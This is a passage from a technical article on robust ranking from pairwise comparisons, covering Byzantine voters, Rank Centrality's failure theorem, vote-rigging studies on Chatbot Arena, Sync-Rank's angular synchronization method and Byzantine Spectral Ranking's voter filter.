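| 51% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 54% | 53% | 44% | 9.1% |
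| 66.7% | 63.3% | 60% | 53.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 72% | 44.4% |

Close contests are the easiest to reverse. Even if honest voters were unanimous, hostile voters could reverse the pair with just over half the votes. (No method can guarantee a good ranking once half the voters are Byzantine, as a later section explains.)

### Bad votes across a whole ranking

Careless and flipping voters do little harm to the order of a full ranking. They change every win rate by the same increasing function, so a strongly transitive table stays strongly transitive. With equal pairing and plenty of votes, the BT fit still gets the order right, but the win rates no longer match the BT model exactly. In the first section's example, A beat B and B beat C two times out of three, and A beat C four times out of five. With 20% flipping voters, the first two rates fall to 60% and A's win rate against C falls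 to 68%, while BT would predict 69.2% from the first two.

Byzantine voters who want B to overtake A can vote for B in all of its contests and against A in all of A's. Let $g$ be the honest gap between their average win rates. If the hostile voters cast a fraction $f$ of the votes on every pair, A's average falls to $1-f$ times its honest value, while B's falls by the same factor and then gains $f$. B overtakes A when

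$$f > \frac{g}{1+g}.$$

A lead of 5 percentage points in average win rate therefore survives if slightly less than 5% of votes are hostile. A 7-point Elo gap is worth at most about 1 percentage point, so about 1% hostile votes would be enough to overturn it.

Collecting more votes reduces chance error but not the hostile share. For a mid-table item with $m$ votes, the average win rate has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. If a fraction $f$ of those votes always favour the item, they raise its average by about $f/2$. The two errors are equal when $m = 1/f^2$, which is 400 votes for 5% and 10,000 votes for 1%. With more votes than that, the hostile votes cause more error than chance does, and confidence intervals don't account for it.

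### The failure theorem for Rank Centrality

Datar and colleagues prove that Rank Centrality has the same problem. The hostile voters in their theorem always vote for the item with the lower weight. This strategy requires knowing only the true order and uses a small part of the power that the Byzantine model gives them.

The theorem assumes a random comparison graph that includes each pair with probability $C \log n/n$, so that each item has about $d = C \log n$ opponents. Each compared pair gets $k$ votes, from voters chosen at random. Let $b$ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Then there are weights for which, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows,

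$$\text{relative L2 error} \;\ge\; \frac{F}{K} \cdot \frac{d}{b(2d+1) + 2\sqrt{b}} \cdot \frac{1 - 1/b}{8\sqrt{2}\,(b+1)}.$$

The middle factor approaches $1/(2b)$ as $n$ grows, so the error stays above a positive constant. The bound doesn't depend on the number of votes per pair, whereas with honest voters the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The reason is easiest to see from a short identity. Let $P$ be the transition matrix of the actual random walk, $\tilde P$ the matrix that honest votes would give on average, and $\Delta = P - \tilde P$. The true weights $\tilde\pi$ stay fixed under $\tilde P$, and the estimated weights $\pi$ stay fixed under $P$. It follows that

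$$(\pi - \tilde\pi)^\top (I - P) = \tilde\pi^\top \Delta.$$

The right side measures how far one step of the corrupted walk moves the true weights. Multiplying by $I - P$ can't lengthen a vector by more than a constant factor, so if that step moves the true weights by a fixed proportion, the final estimate must also be wrong by at least a fixed proportion. Chance errors go in different directions and cancel as votes accumulate, but these hostile votes all shift weight from stronger items to weaker ones. The proof uses a table in which half the items have weight 1 and half have weight $b$, because if all the weights were equal, there would be no stronger items to shift weight from.

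For $b = 3$ and a Byzantine fraction of 20%, the bound guarantees a relative error of only about 0.0005. For any $b$, it is at most 0.4% of $F/K$. One step of the proof omits the divisor $d_{\max}$ from the transition matrix. Restoring it reduces the bound in this example to about a third of that value, but the error still doesn't vanish.

The actual error in the proof's example is much larger than the bound. Suppose every pair is compared, with $b = 3$. Honest voters choose the heavier item 75% of the time, and if 20% of voters are Byzantine, this falls to 60%. The random walk then gives the two groups weights in the ratio 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, a relative L2 error of 0.27, which is over 500 times the bound. The heavier items still rank above the lighter ones until a third of the voters are Byzantine. The theorem covers only the weights, not the point at which the order fails.

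### Four voting strategies against 200 items

The experiments in the same paper are more informative about the order. Datar and colleagues simulated 200 items with weights drawn evenly between 1 and 100. About half of all pairs met, with 100 votes each, so every trial had roughly a million votes and chance played little part. They averaged ten trials for each of four Byzantine strategies:

- Fixed order: the voters agree on a random order in advance and always follow it.
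- Opposite: they always vote for the weaker item.
- Probabilistic opposite: they flip honest answers.
- Random subset: for each pair, they either vote honestly or vote for the weaker item, with equal probability.

For most strategies, Rank Centrality's L2 error grew roughly in proportion to the Byzantine fraction. The fixed-order and opposite strategies caused the largest errors, even though fixed-order voters don't need to know anything about the items. The opposite strategy damaged the order most. At a Byzantine fraction of about 0.3, it brought Kendall's tau close to zero, so the ranking was no better than a random one.

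Increasing the number of items improved neither the L2 error nor tau when the Byzantine voters used the fixed-order strategy. These tests used Byzantine fractions between 0.1 and 0.2, and as many votes per pair as there were items.

A calculation with average win rates gives almost the same breaking point. Suppose A is directly above B in the true order. Voters who always choose the weaker item treat A and B alike against every other opponent. They favour B only when the two meet, which is one contest in $n-1$. If every pair meets equally often, A therefore stays ahead until

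$$\frac{f}{1-f} > (n-1)\,g.$$

With weights spread evenly between 1 and 100, neighbours near the top swap places when the Byzantine fraction reaches about 16%. Neighbours at a weight of 50 swap at about 30%, and those at a weight of 25 at about 45%. Neighbouring weights near the top differ by a smaller percentage, so honest votes separate them less. As the Byzantine fraction rises, the ranking by average win rate reverses from the top down, and its tau reaches zero at about 32%.

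So someone who cares mainly about the top few items should worry well before the hostile fraction reaches 30%. This strategy is also a poor way to attack a particular pair. A far smaller fraction of voters can reverse two neighbours by concentrating on their contests, as in the earlier calculation for A and B.

### Careless votes on Chatbot Arena

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested the effect of careless voting using the Chatbot Arena data from the previous section's audit. They treated the existing ranking of 64 models as correct, replaced a share of the votes with random ones, and tracked three models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

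These moves look like the effect of chance in a part of the table where scores are close. On average, random votes shrink every margin equally, which wouldn't change the order, but here one model rose while another fell. For a model in fairly even contests, replacing a fraction $r$ of its votes with random ones typically moves its score by about $\sqrt{2r}$ standard errors, or 0.45 for 10%. If a shift of half a standard error moves a model five places, the ranking was already uncertain before any votes were replaced. If careless voters make up a steady share of users, collecting more votes will reduce the problem.

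Such votes would be hard to remove by looking for disagreement, because a sincere vote on a subjective question can look just like a careless one. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance), did not exceed 0.28 on any criterion.

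### Hostile votes on Chatbot Arena

The same paper simulates a developer who votes for their own model whenever they recognise it. With 10% hostile votes, the three models rose from 21st to 17th, from 36th to 29th and from 39th to 28th. The 10% is probably a share of each model's own contests, because 10% of all votes would have given each model about three times as many hostile wins as it had real votes, and would surely have raised it further. This attacker knows the output probabilities of their own model and faces almost no quality control.

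Recognising a model is a real obstacle, because Arena hides the names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Chatbot Arena's developers, assumes an attacker who is right 95% of the time about whether the target model is present. The attacker votes only when they think it is, so they have to sit through many contests for each vote they cast. The paper estimates both numbers by simulation:

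| Change in the target's rank | Hostile votes | Contests the attacker must enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The model in second place had about 20,000 votes, so 696 more is about 3.5% of its total. The simulations assume no effective defences, but Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot test. At the time, the developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

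An attacker who votes in every contest can do more with the same access, because votes between two other models also affect the target's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. They report that rigging only hundreds of new votes can improve a model's rank. Their detailed results start at 5,000 votes and follow a target that began in 92nd place:

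| Contests the attacker enters | Places gained, voting only when the target appears | Places gained, voting in every contest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

Since 5,000 votes, or 0.3% of the dataset, produced a shift of five places, a few hundred votes could plausibly gain one place in a crowded part of the table. The result doesn't show that a few hundred votes could decide who leads, although *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) summarises it as a significant change to the top rankings.

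The table's figures are also for an ideal attacker, who has all the past votes, can identify every model, knows how the platform picks pairs, and is the only one voting at the time. Min and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time, always with 20,000 hostile votes. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the contests, the gain fell from 10 places to between 4 and 6. When the target never appeared in the attacker's contests, the gain was still 5 or 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by at most two places. The strictest rule for discarding results that were unlikely given the existing scores reduced the gain to 6 or 7 places, but such a rule would also discard many honest upsets.

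In a more realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and an attacker who had to guess the models' identities, average gains were three to five places. Oyarhoseini and colleagues later found a more efficient way to choose votes. Their attacker needed about 74 votes on average to move a model across a chosen boundary in the ranking, compared with 92 for the earlier strategy. However, these models started right next to the boundary, so the moves were short.

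### Larger leaderboards and sharp thresholds

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested strategic votes on a newer Arena dataset of about 100,000 votes and 55 models. They assumed that the attacker can identify the models and gave the attacker up to 10,000 votes, about 10% of the total. Models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they already had more votes.

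The number of hostile votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so 2% would be about 185,000. But the total is a poor measure of how safe any one rank is, because new models have few votes of their own. A few dozen extra losses would erase the 4-point lead described in the previous section, if they passed the site's filters.

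It is less clear whether rankings fail suddenly at some level of manipulation. The April abstract of *Ranking Abuse via Strategic Pairwise Data Perturbations* (Yao, Zheng and Long, 2026) reports a sharp phase transition, where beyond a small budget a limited number of strategic voters significantly alter the ranking. The June revision replaces this with the more cautious "regime-dependent sensitivity". The attacker in this study knows almost everything about the data and the method, and chooses which comparisons to change. On one dataset, changing between 0.01% and 0.1% of the comparisons moved the target by 2 to about 14 places. On synthetic BT data, the target moved by at most one place.

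The one-pair arithmetic suggests that a ranking is unlikely to have a single threshold. Each pair has a sharp threshold, but it depends on how close the contest is, so a ranking with a wide range of gaps should fail gradually. A sudden change is more likely when many items are nearly tied. Similarly, Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rivals within 50 Elo points above a model best predicted how far strategic votes could move it.

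They also tested an attack that a filter for dishonest voters would not detect. A user who knows that a model is unusually good in one language can submit many prompts in that language and vote sincerely each time. Adding up to 10,000 such contests, copied from real ones, raised some models by as many as 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight.

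## Ranking by angles on a circle with Sync-Rank

Sync-Rank is a spectral ranking method that limits how much any single wrong comparison can affect the result. It works best when each comparison shows how many places apart two items are as well as which one won. A goal difference is a rough measure of that distance. *Sync-Rank* (Cucuringu, 2015) turned such differences into angles so that the items could be ranked with an existing method for recovering angles.

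The existing method solves angular synchronization, the problem of recovering unknown angles from noisy measurements of their pairwise differences. Singer (2009), in *Angular Synchronization by Eigenvectors and Semidefinite Programming*, studied the case where many measurements are outliers, random values that carry no information about the true angles. Similar problems arise in setting a network's clocks from measured time differences and in reconstructing a surface from noisy measurements of its slope.

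### The method step by step

Let $r_i$ be the rank of item $i$, with 1 the best. A comparison of items $i$ and $j$ reports a number $C_{ij}$, which is a noisy version of $r_i - r_j$. A negative number therefore means that $i$ is the better item. Sync-Rank then works as follows:

1. Turn each reported difference into an angle, $\Theta_{ij} = \pi\, C_{ij}/(n-1)$.
2. Build a complex matrix $H$ with $H_{ij} = e^{\iota\Theta_{ij}}$ for every compared pair and zero elsewhere, where $\iota = \sqrt{-1}$. Since $\Theta_{ji} = -\Theta_{ij}$, the matrix is Hermitian, which guarantees real eigenvalues.
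3. Divide each row by that item's number of opponents, and compute the top eigenvector. The direction of each complex entry is the estimated angle of that item.
4. Sort the items by angle.
5. Choose where the list starts. The eigenvector gives the angles only up to a common rotation, so the sorted list may begin with the wrong item. Try all $n$ cyclic shifts of the list and keep the one with the fewest upsets, which are comparisons that contradict the order.

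The eigenvector is an approximate answer to a harder problem. Ideally one would choose the angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j - \Theta_{ij}).$$

Each comparison contributes 1 if the angles match it exactly and less if they don't. The sum of these contributions can have many local peaks, and for large $n$ nobody knows a reliable way to find the highest. If we write $z_i = e^{\iota\theta_i}$, the sum is half of $z^* H z$, where every $z_i$ must have length 1. Singer's method drops these $n$ conditions and requires only that the squared lengths add up to $n$. The solution is then the top eigenvector of $H$. Cucuringu divides the rows of $H$ first, which keeps items with many opponents from dominating.

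Sync-Rank can also estimate the angles by solving a semidefinite program instead of computing an eigenvector. Any set of angles defines a matrix $X$ with entries $z_i \bar z_j$, which has ones on its diagonal, no negative eigenvalues and rank one. The program drops only the rank condition, which makes the problem convex. If the solution still has rank one, it gives the best angles for the original problem, and the relaxation is called tight. This often happened in Cucuringu's simulations when the noise was moderate, and he credits the explanation to Afonso Bandeira, Nicolas Boumal and Amit Singer's *Tightness of the maximum likelihood semidefinite relaxation for angular synchronization* (2014). Solving the program is much slower than computing the eigenvector and becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 items.

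### Why half a circle

The formula in step 1 places the best item at 0° and the worst at 180°. If the ranks went all the way around the circle, the best and worst items would be neighbours, and a little noise could swap them. Leaving half the circle empty keeps them far apart.

The circle also limits the effect of errors. In a least-squares fit, the pull of a comparison is proportional to its error. In the sum of cosines, the pull is the sine of the error. For small errors the two are nearly the same, but the sine never exceeds 1. It peaks at an error of 90° and falls back to zero at 180°. The worst possible error in a reported difference is $2(n-1)$ places, or $2\pi$ radians, so the hardest pull under least squares is about six times the hardest pull on the circle. (This describes the sum of cosines exactly and the eigenvector only approximately.)

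Angles of 180° and −180° are the same, so reversing the comparison between the best and worst items leaves the matrix $H$ unchanged. In least squares, that reversal would be the largest error.

### An example with four items

Suppose four items have true ranks 1 to 4, and every reported rank difference is correct except one, which puts item 3 two places above item 1 instead of two places below. With four items, each place corresponds to 60° on the circle.

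| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares score | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| True angle | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
| Angle from the eigenvector | −23° | 60° | 143° | 180° |

When every pair has been compared, an item's least-squares score is the average of its reported differences, counting its difference from itself as zero. For item 1 this is (−1 + 2 − 3)/4 = −0.5. The single error produces a three-way tie for first place.

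On the circle, the reported angle between items 1 and 3 is 120° and the true angle is −120°, an error of 240°. Turning 240° one way is the same as turning 120° the other way, so the error pushes the two items further apart instead of pulling them past each other. Both move 23° from their true positions, but the order around the circle is still correct.

Measured from 0° to 360°, item 1 is at 337°, so the sorted list is 2, 3, 4, 1. Its cyclic shifts have these numbers of upsets:

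| Order | Upsets |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |

Sync-Rank therefore returns the correct order. It also does so if we reverse any one of the other five differences instead.

We need the sizes of the differences here. If we knew only who won, the orders 2, 3, 1, 4 and 3, 1, 2, 4 would also have one upset each, and we could not tell from the data which of the three was right.

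A linear fit that minimises absolute instead of squared errors also limits the effect of an outlier, and it too gives 1, 2, 3, 4 in this example. Cucuringu cites observations by Singer and by Yu that angles are more robust to outliers than either kind of linear fit, but his own experiments don't include the absolute-error version.

### Simulations with numerical differences

Cucuringu compared Sync-Rank with four main rivals:

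- Least squares, the method behind HodgeRank, finds the scores whose differences best match the reported ones.
- Singular-value ranking relies on the fact that a table of exact differences has rank two, and reads the order from one of the table's top two singular vectors.
- Serial-Rank, which Fogel, d'Aspremont and Vojnovic introduced in 2014, places two items close together if they have similar results against the same opponents.
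- Rank Centrality, the random walk from losers to winners, needed an adjustment because each pair had only one comparison. In the adjusted version, a larger reported difference counts as a higher win rate.

The simulations used two kinds of noise. Multiplicative uniform noise multiplies each true difference by a random factor between $1-\eta$ and $1+\eta$. With $\eta = 50\%$, a true difference of 10 places becomes a number between 5 and 15. This noise can change who won only if $\eta$ is above 100%. The outlier model keeps each difference exactly right with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise replaces it with a random number between $-(n-1)$ and $n-1$. Cucuringu considers multiplicative noise more realistic for most applications.

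With 200 items and numerical input, both versions of Sync-Rank put far fewer pairs in the wrong order than any rival, whether 20%, 50% or all of the pairs were compared. In one illustration with 100 items and half the pairs compared, all the methods did well without noise, but only Sync-Rank found a somewhat accurate order when 75% of the comparisons were outliers.

Suppose there are 200 items, every pair has been compared, and 35% of the comparisons are outliers. By a rough calculation, the typical error for an item in the middle of the ranking is then about 3 places with Sync-Rank and 8 with least squares. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so least squares would need about seven times as many comparisons to match Sync-Rank.

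However, the outlier model suits Sync-Rank unusually well. Sync-Rank converts a random number between $-(n-1)$ and $n-1$ to a nearly uniform random angle on the circle. Singer's method was designed for such errors, which cancel because their directions are random.

In another test, 75 of 250 items had perfect comparisons among themselves, and all other comparisons were pure noise. Sync-Rank kept the 75 in almost perfect order relative to one another, but the other methods did not. Sync-Rank can also use known ranks as constraints in the semidefinite program. When Cucuringu fixed the true ranks of 10 or 25 out of 200 items this way, the order of the rest became significantly more accurate.

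### With only wins and losses, the advantage disappears

When the comparisons recorded only a winner, Sync-Rank was about as accurate as competing methods. This is because every reported difference is then 1 or −1, so with 200 items every angle is ±0.9°. At such small angles, the sine of an error nearly equals the error, and the eigenvector equation reduces to the equation for least squares. If every pair has met, Sync-Rank and least squares both rank items by their number of wins.

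This matters for a platform such as Arena, where voters pick a winner but don't say by how much. With enough votes per pair, one could convert win rates into numerical differences before applying Sync-Rank, but one would have to choose the scale. If the differences cover only a few degrees, the limit on outliers never takes effect, and if they cover too much of the circle, the top and bottom of the ranking end up next to each other.

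For win/loss data, Cucuringu proposes estimating the difference between two items from their comparisons with other items. The superiority score of $i$ over $j$ is the number of items that lost to $i$ but beat $j$, minus the number that lost to $j$ but beat $i$. The more items lie between the two, the larger the estimated difference. On the simulated data, this version did worse than ordinary Sync-Rank.

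Sync-Rank can do much worse than other methods on win/loss data. In a simulation with 100 items, five judges, all pairs compared and at most 20% outliers, running Serial-Rank on the average of the judges' tables gave errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those of the other methods. On numerical data with outliers, the circle methods were the most accurate. To combine judges on the circle, one adds their matrices $H$ and takes the top eigenvector of the sum.

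### Football, Halo 2 and basketball

The tests on real data show little advantage over least squares. In the English Premier League, each pair of teams meets twice a season. Cucuringu turned these results into four kinds of input: the net number of wins, the total goal difference, and the sign of each. The table gives the number of upsets for the 2013–14 season. (All the counts are even, so the paper probably counts each upset twice.)

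| Input | Sync-Rank | Least squares | Serial-Rank | Rank Centrality | Singular values | Official table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net wins | 44 | 44 | 44 | 46 | 66 | 54 |
| Sign of net wins | 42 | 42 | 40 | 44 | 54 | 54 |
| Goal difference | 66 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 78 | 64 |
| Sign of goal difference | 46 | 46 | 52 | 52 | 78 | 64 |

Sync-Rank and least squares tie on every row because they rank every team identically for all four inputs. The angles are small here too. With 20 teams, one goal or one win corresponds to 9.5°, and even for an error of 19° the pull on the circle is only 2% weaker than under least squares. We therefore can't judge the benefits of the circle from this season.

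The second dataset comes from a test version of the video game Halo 2. Removing players with fewer than three games leaves 535, with about 23 opponents each. Sync-Rank, least squares and Rank Centrality had the fewest upsets for all four kinds of input.

The third covers US college basketball from 1985 to 2014, with a separate ranking for each season. In 2014, 351 teams played 5,362 games, or about 30 games per team. Sync-Rank, least squares and Rank Centrality again gave very similar results, and singular-value ranking and Serial-Rank were clearly worse. But the version of Sync-Rank with superiority scores did about twice as well as any other method. Cucuringu suggests this version does well because teams mostly play others of similar strength.

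The upset counts use the same games that produced the rankings, so they measure how well a ranking fits past results and don't test whether it predicts new ones. They also ignore margins, which probably explains why Sync-Rank and least squares had fewer upsets when they used only the sign of the goal difference than when they used the goal difference itself.

### How many random outliers the method can survive

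Singer's analysis explains why the eigenvector can tolerate so many outliers. Every correct comparison contributes 1 to the sum $z^* H z$ at the true angles. Each outlier contributes a step of length 1 in a random direction, and these steps mostly cancel. With 400 items there are 79,800 pairs, so if only 10% of the comparisons are correct, they add up to 7,980, while the 71,820 outliers typically add up to about 268.

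This isn't the whole story, because the noise might favour some other set of angles by chance. If a share $p$ of the comparisons is correct, the matrix is the sum of a signal with eigenvalue $np$ and a random matrix whose largest eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt{n}$ when $p$ is small. Random matrix theory shows that the top eigenvector starts to reflect the true angles when $np$ exceeds half of that, which gives the threshold

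$$p > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 400 items, this is 5%. Singer's simulations with 400 items and every pair compared match the theory well. The correlation measures how closely the estimated angles agree with the true ones, and it would be about 0.05 if the two were unrelated.

| Correct comparisons | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.99 |
| 15% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 7.5% | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
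| 2.5% | 0.06 |

The threshold guarantees only that the angles are better than chance. With 400 items on a half circle, neighbours are 0.45° apart. When 15% of the comparisons are correct, the correlation is 0.97, but the typical angle is still off by about 13°, or nearly 30 places. So the method can recover the broad order from mostly useless data, but it will put many neighbours in the wrong order.

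The threshold is higher if voters compare only some of the pairs. Singer's experiments suggest a threshold of roughly $\sqrt{n/(2m)}$ for $m$ comparisons, which is one over the square root of the average number of opponents per item. For 400 items with 20 opponents each, about 22% of the comparisons would have to be correct. Singer also proves that accurate recovery is impossible when $p$ is far below $\sqrt{n/m}$, so no method can do much better.

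Cucuringu gives a different threshold for random comparison graphs, $\sqrt{n^5/(8m^3)}$. Singer derived this formula for another kind of graph, whose items are points on a sphere and whose links mostly join close neighbours, and described it as far from tight. In the example with 20 opponents, it would require 450% of the comparisons to be correct, which is impossible.

Singer also compared the two relaxations with a least-squares fit to the same angles, using 200 items on a graph of this kind with about 30 neighbours each. With 30% outliers, the correlation was 0.98 for the eigenvector, 0.99 for the semidefinite program and 0.79 for least squares. With 60% outliers, the figures were 0.84, 0.89 and 0.05. The semidefinite program was somewhat more accurate than the eigenvector, and both were far more accurate than least squares.

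### A theorem about the best angles

Rao (2025), in *A theoretical guarantee for SyncRank*, analyses the semidefinite program under a different kind of noise. Every pair is compared, and the observed matrix is

$$C = zz^* + \sigma W,$$

where $z$ contains the true angles as complex numbers of length 1, $W$ is complex Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each entry, and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The theorem states that the relaxation is tight with probability at least $1 - O(n^{-2})$ if

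$$\sigma \le c_0 \sqrt{\frac{n}{\log n}}$$

for some constant $c_0$. The abstract describes this as exact recovery of the ranking, which goes further than the theorem. Tightness means that the program finds the angles that best fit the noisy data. These can differ from the true angles, and sorting them can give the wrong order.

Rao's own error bound shows how large the difference is. It limits the error in every angle to a constant times

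$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}.$$

At the highest noise level the theorem allows, this is a fixed angle that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. But neighbouring items are only $\pi/(n-1)$ apart, and to guarantee their order, each error has to be less than half of that. The bound ensures this only if $\sigma$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}.$$

The two noise levels differ by a factor of $n$, ignoring constants. For 500 items, the theorem's limit is about $9c_0$, while the noise scale for recovering the exact order is about 0.02.

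A sharper error bound wouldn't close this gap. With Gaussian noise, the typical error in an angle is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$ radians. For 100 items and $\sigma = 1$, that is 4°, more than twice the 1.8° between neighbours. Ranking every pair of neighbours correctly requires a noise level of the same order as the one from Rao's bound.

The simulations also fall short of exact recovery, although one run with 30 items and weak noise produced a perfect order. In larger tests, with 100 to 500 items, more than 90% of pairs were in the right order when the noise was no stronger than the signal, and more than 85% were when $\sigma = 0.3\sqrt{n/\log n}$. Rao also reports that accuracy at a fixed noise level hardly changed between 100 and 500 items, although the theorem's noise limit almost doubles over that range. The simulations therefore only weakly support the predicted scaling.

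Even so, the theorem explains why a convex program can solve an apparently intractable problem under heavy noise, and its error bound still gives an approximately correct order if $\sigma$ is a small enough fraction of the limit. But the theorem holds for any set of angles, so it isn't specific to ranking. It also assumes a full table of comparisons with Gaussian noise, which sparse votes don't resemble.

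### Singular values and neural networks

Later work improved the weakest of the competing spectral methods. In a table of exact differences, the top two singular values are equal, so a computer can return any perpendicular pair of singular vectors in the plane they span. Cucuringu's version picked whichever of the two gave fewer upsets, but neither has to match the true order. This may be why it did so badly in the football tests.

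d'Aspremont, Cucuringu and Tyagi (2019), in *Ranking and synchronization from pairwise measurements via SVD*, use the whole plane. Without noise, it contains both the true scores, centred at zero, and a vector whose entries are all equal. Their method, SVD-RS, finds the direction in the plane closest to the constant vector and ranks items by the direction perpendicular to it. A second version, SVD-NRS, first rescales the table so that items with many or large differences don't dominate. Both return scores as well as an order, which Sync-Rank does not.

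These methods have guarantees for random outliers. If the true scores are 1 to $n$ and the share of correct comparisons is fixed, on the order of $n^{4/3}(\log n)^{2/3}$ comparisons are enough to keep every item within a small multiple of $n/\log n$ places of its true position. According to Rao, a 2024 paper by Zhong and Ling reduces this to the order of $n \log n$. These results limit how far an item can be from its true position, so they don't guarantee an exact order either.

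Unlike Sync-Rank's circle, SVD-RS doesn't limit an outlier's influence. In the four-item example, it ties items 1 and 3 for first place and puts item 2 behind them.

d'Aspremont and colleagues compared nine methods, including Sync-Rank and a BT fit, on simulated data with random outliers. The results depended on how the true scores were distributed:

- With 1,000 items, evenly spread scores and every pair compared, the singular-value methods were among the best, and only Sync-Rank, least squares and simple row sums matched or slightly beat them.
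- With 3,000 items, evenly spread scores and 1% of the pairs compared, the leading methods were Sync-Rank, least squares, row sums and SpringRank, which models comparisons as springs between items. BT came next, followed by the singular-value methods.
- With 3,000 items and skewed scores, where most items are weak and a few are very strong, Sync-Rank put far fewer pairs in the wrong order than any other method.

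The advantage over least squares was therefore clearest for skewed scores. This is probably because limiting the influence of outliers matters more when most true differences are small but an outlier can be as large as the gap between the strongest and weakest items.

On the basketball data, Sync-Rank had the fewest upsets and BT was close behind, but their rankings had an average correlation of only 86% over 30 seasons. Because two methods can fit the same games about equally well and still order the teams differently, a small difference in upsets is a poor reason to prefer one order. The singular-value methods came sixth and eighth out of nine. d'Aspremont and colleagues also cite an independent comparison by the developers of SpringRank, in which SpringRank and Sync-Rank were the most accurate on average at matching the direction of the comparisons.

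A more flexible approach is to learn the ranking procedure. *GNNRank* (2022) does this with a graph neural network, which computes each item's score by passing information along the links of the comparison graph.

### Random outliers and chosen attacks

All the guarantees above assume random errors, and Singer's argument depends on that assumption. Rao describes completely random comparisons as adversarial outliers, but Byzantine voters can choose errors that don't cancel.

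Suppose 20% of the comparisons among 400 items are correct, 25% follow the exact reverse of the true order, and the rest are random. Because the reversed comparisons are consistent with one another, they produce an eigenvalue of about 100, against 80 for the true order, so the top eigenvector follows the reversed order. The same sensitivity to consistent comparisons that let Sync-Rank find 75 reliable items in pure noise lets a consistent minority determine the ranking when most honest comparisons are poor.

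An attack on a single item needs far fewer comparisons. In a 400-item ranking where every pair has met and all the honest comparisons are exact, an item in the middle typically moves less than two places if 10% of its comparisons are random outliers. If hostile voters control the same 10% and shift each reported difference by 200 places in the item's favour, every error is a quarter turn in the same direction. The item's angle then moves by about 6.3°, or 14 places. Under least squares, the same voters could move it about 40 places by always reporting the largest possible difference.

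## Filtering hostile voters with Byzantine Spectral Ranking

The methods so far pool the votes on each pair and ignore who cast them. Datar and colleagues showed that Rank Centrality fails against Byzantine voters, then designed Byzantine Spectral Ranking (BSR), which keeps each voter's answers together. BSR looks for groups of voters whose answers deviate in the same direction, removes them, and runs Rank Centrality on the remaining votes. In theory, this works against any strategy as long as the Byzantine voters are a minority. BSR requires the operator to choose the voters, identify them, and assign each of them many comparisons.

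### The filter step by step

The pseudocode that Datar and colleagues give treats one item at a time. For an item $i$ with $d_i$ opponents in the comparison graph, it works as follows:

1. Pick $k$ voters at random and ask each of them to compare $i$ with all $d_i$ opponents. Let $y_{jv}$ be 1 if voter $v$ prefers $i$ to opponent $j$, and 0 otherwise.
2. Take a pattern $\xi$ that gives each opponent a plus or a minus sign. Compute every voter's signed sum, $\sum_j \xi_j\, y_{jv}$, and the median of these sums.
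3. Mark every voter whose sum is at least $5\delta$ from the median, where $\delta = \sqrt{\tfrac{Q}{2}\, d_i \log k}$ and $Q$ is a parameter of at least 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all $2^{d_i}$ patterns. If the number of voters marked under any one pattern reaches $8k^{1-Q} + 8d_{\max}$, remove those voters' answers about item $i$.
5. Use the remaining answers to fill in the row for item $i$ in the Rank Centrality matrix.

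After doing this for every item, the method computes the stationary distribution as usual. Each item has its own panel of voters, so a voter removed from one panel can still count in another.

### A bloc that no single pair reveals

Suppose item A has 16 opponents, all as strong as A, and 100 voters each compare A with all of them. Honest voters choose A half the time. Twenty colluders want to push down eight of the opponents and raise the other eight, so they always vote for A against the first eight and against A when it faces the others.

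Checking one pair at a time doesn't expose the colluders. A wins about 60% of its votes against each of the first eight opponents, as it would if it were slightly stronger, and in each of these pairs about 40 honest voters give the same answer as the 20 colluders. Counting how often each voter chooses A doesn't help either, because the colluders choose A eight times, which is exactly the average for honest voters.

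If the first eight opponents now get a plus and the others a minus, an honest voter's signed sum averages 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while every colluder's sum is 8. The colluders pull the median up to about 1, but they are still 7 away from it. If the filter removes voters who are at least 6 from the median when there are at least ten of them, it removes all 20 colluders and about one honest voter. It has to try all 65,536 sign patterns because nobody knows in advance which opponents a bloc will favour.

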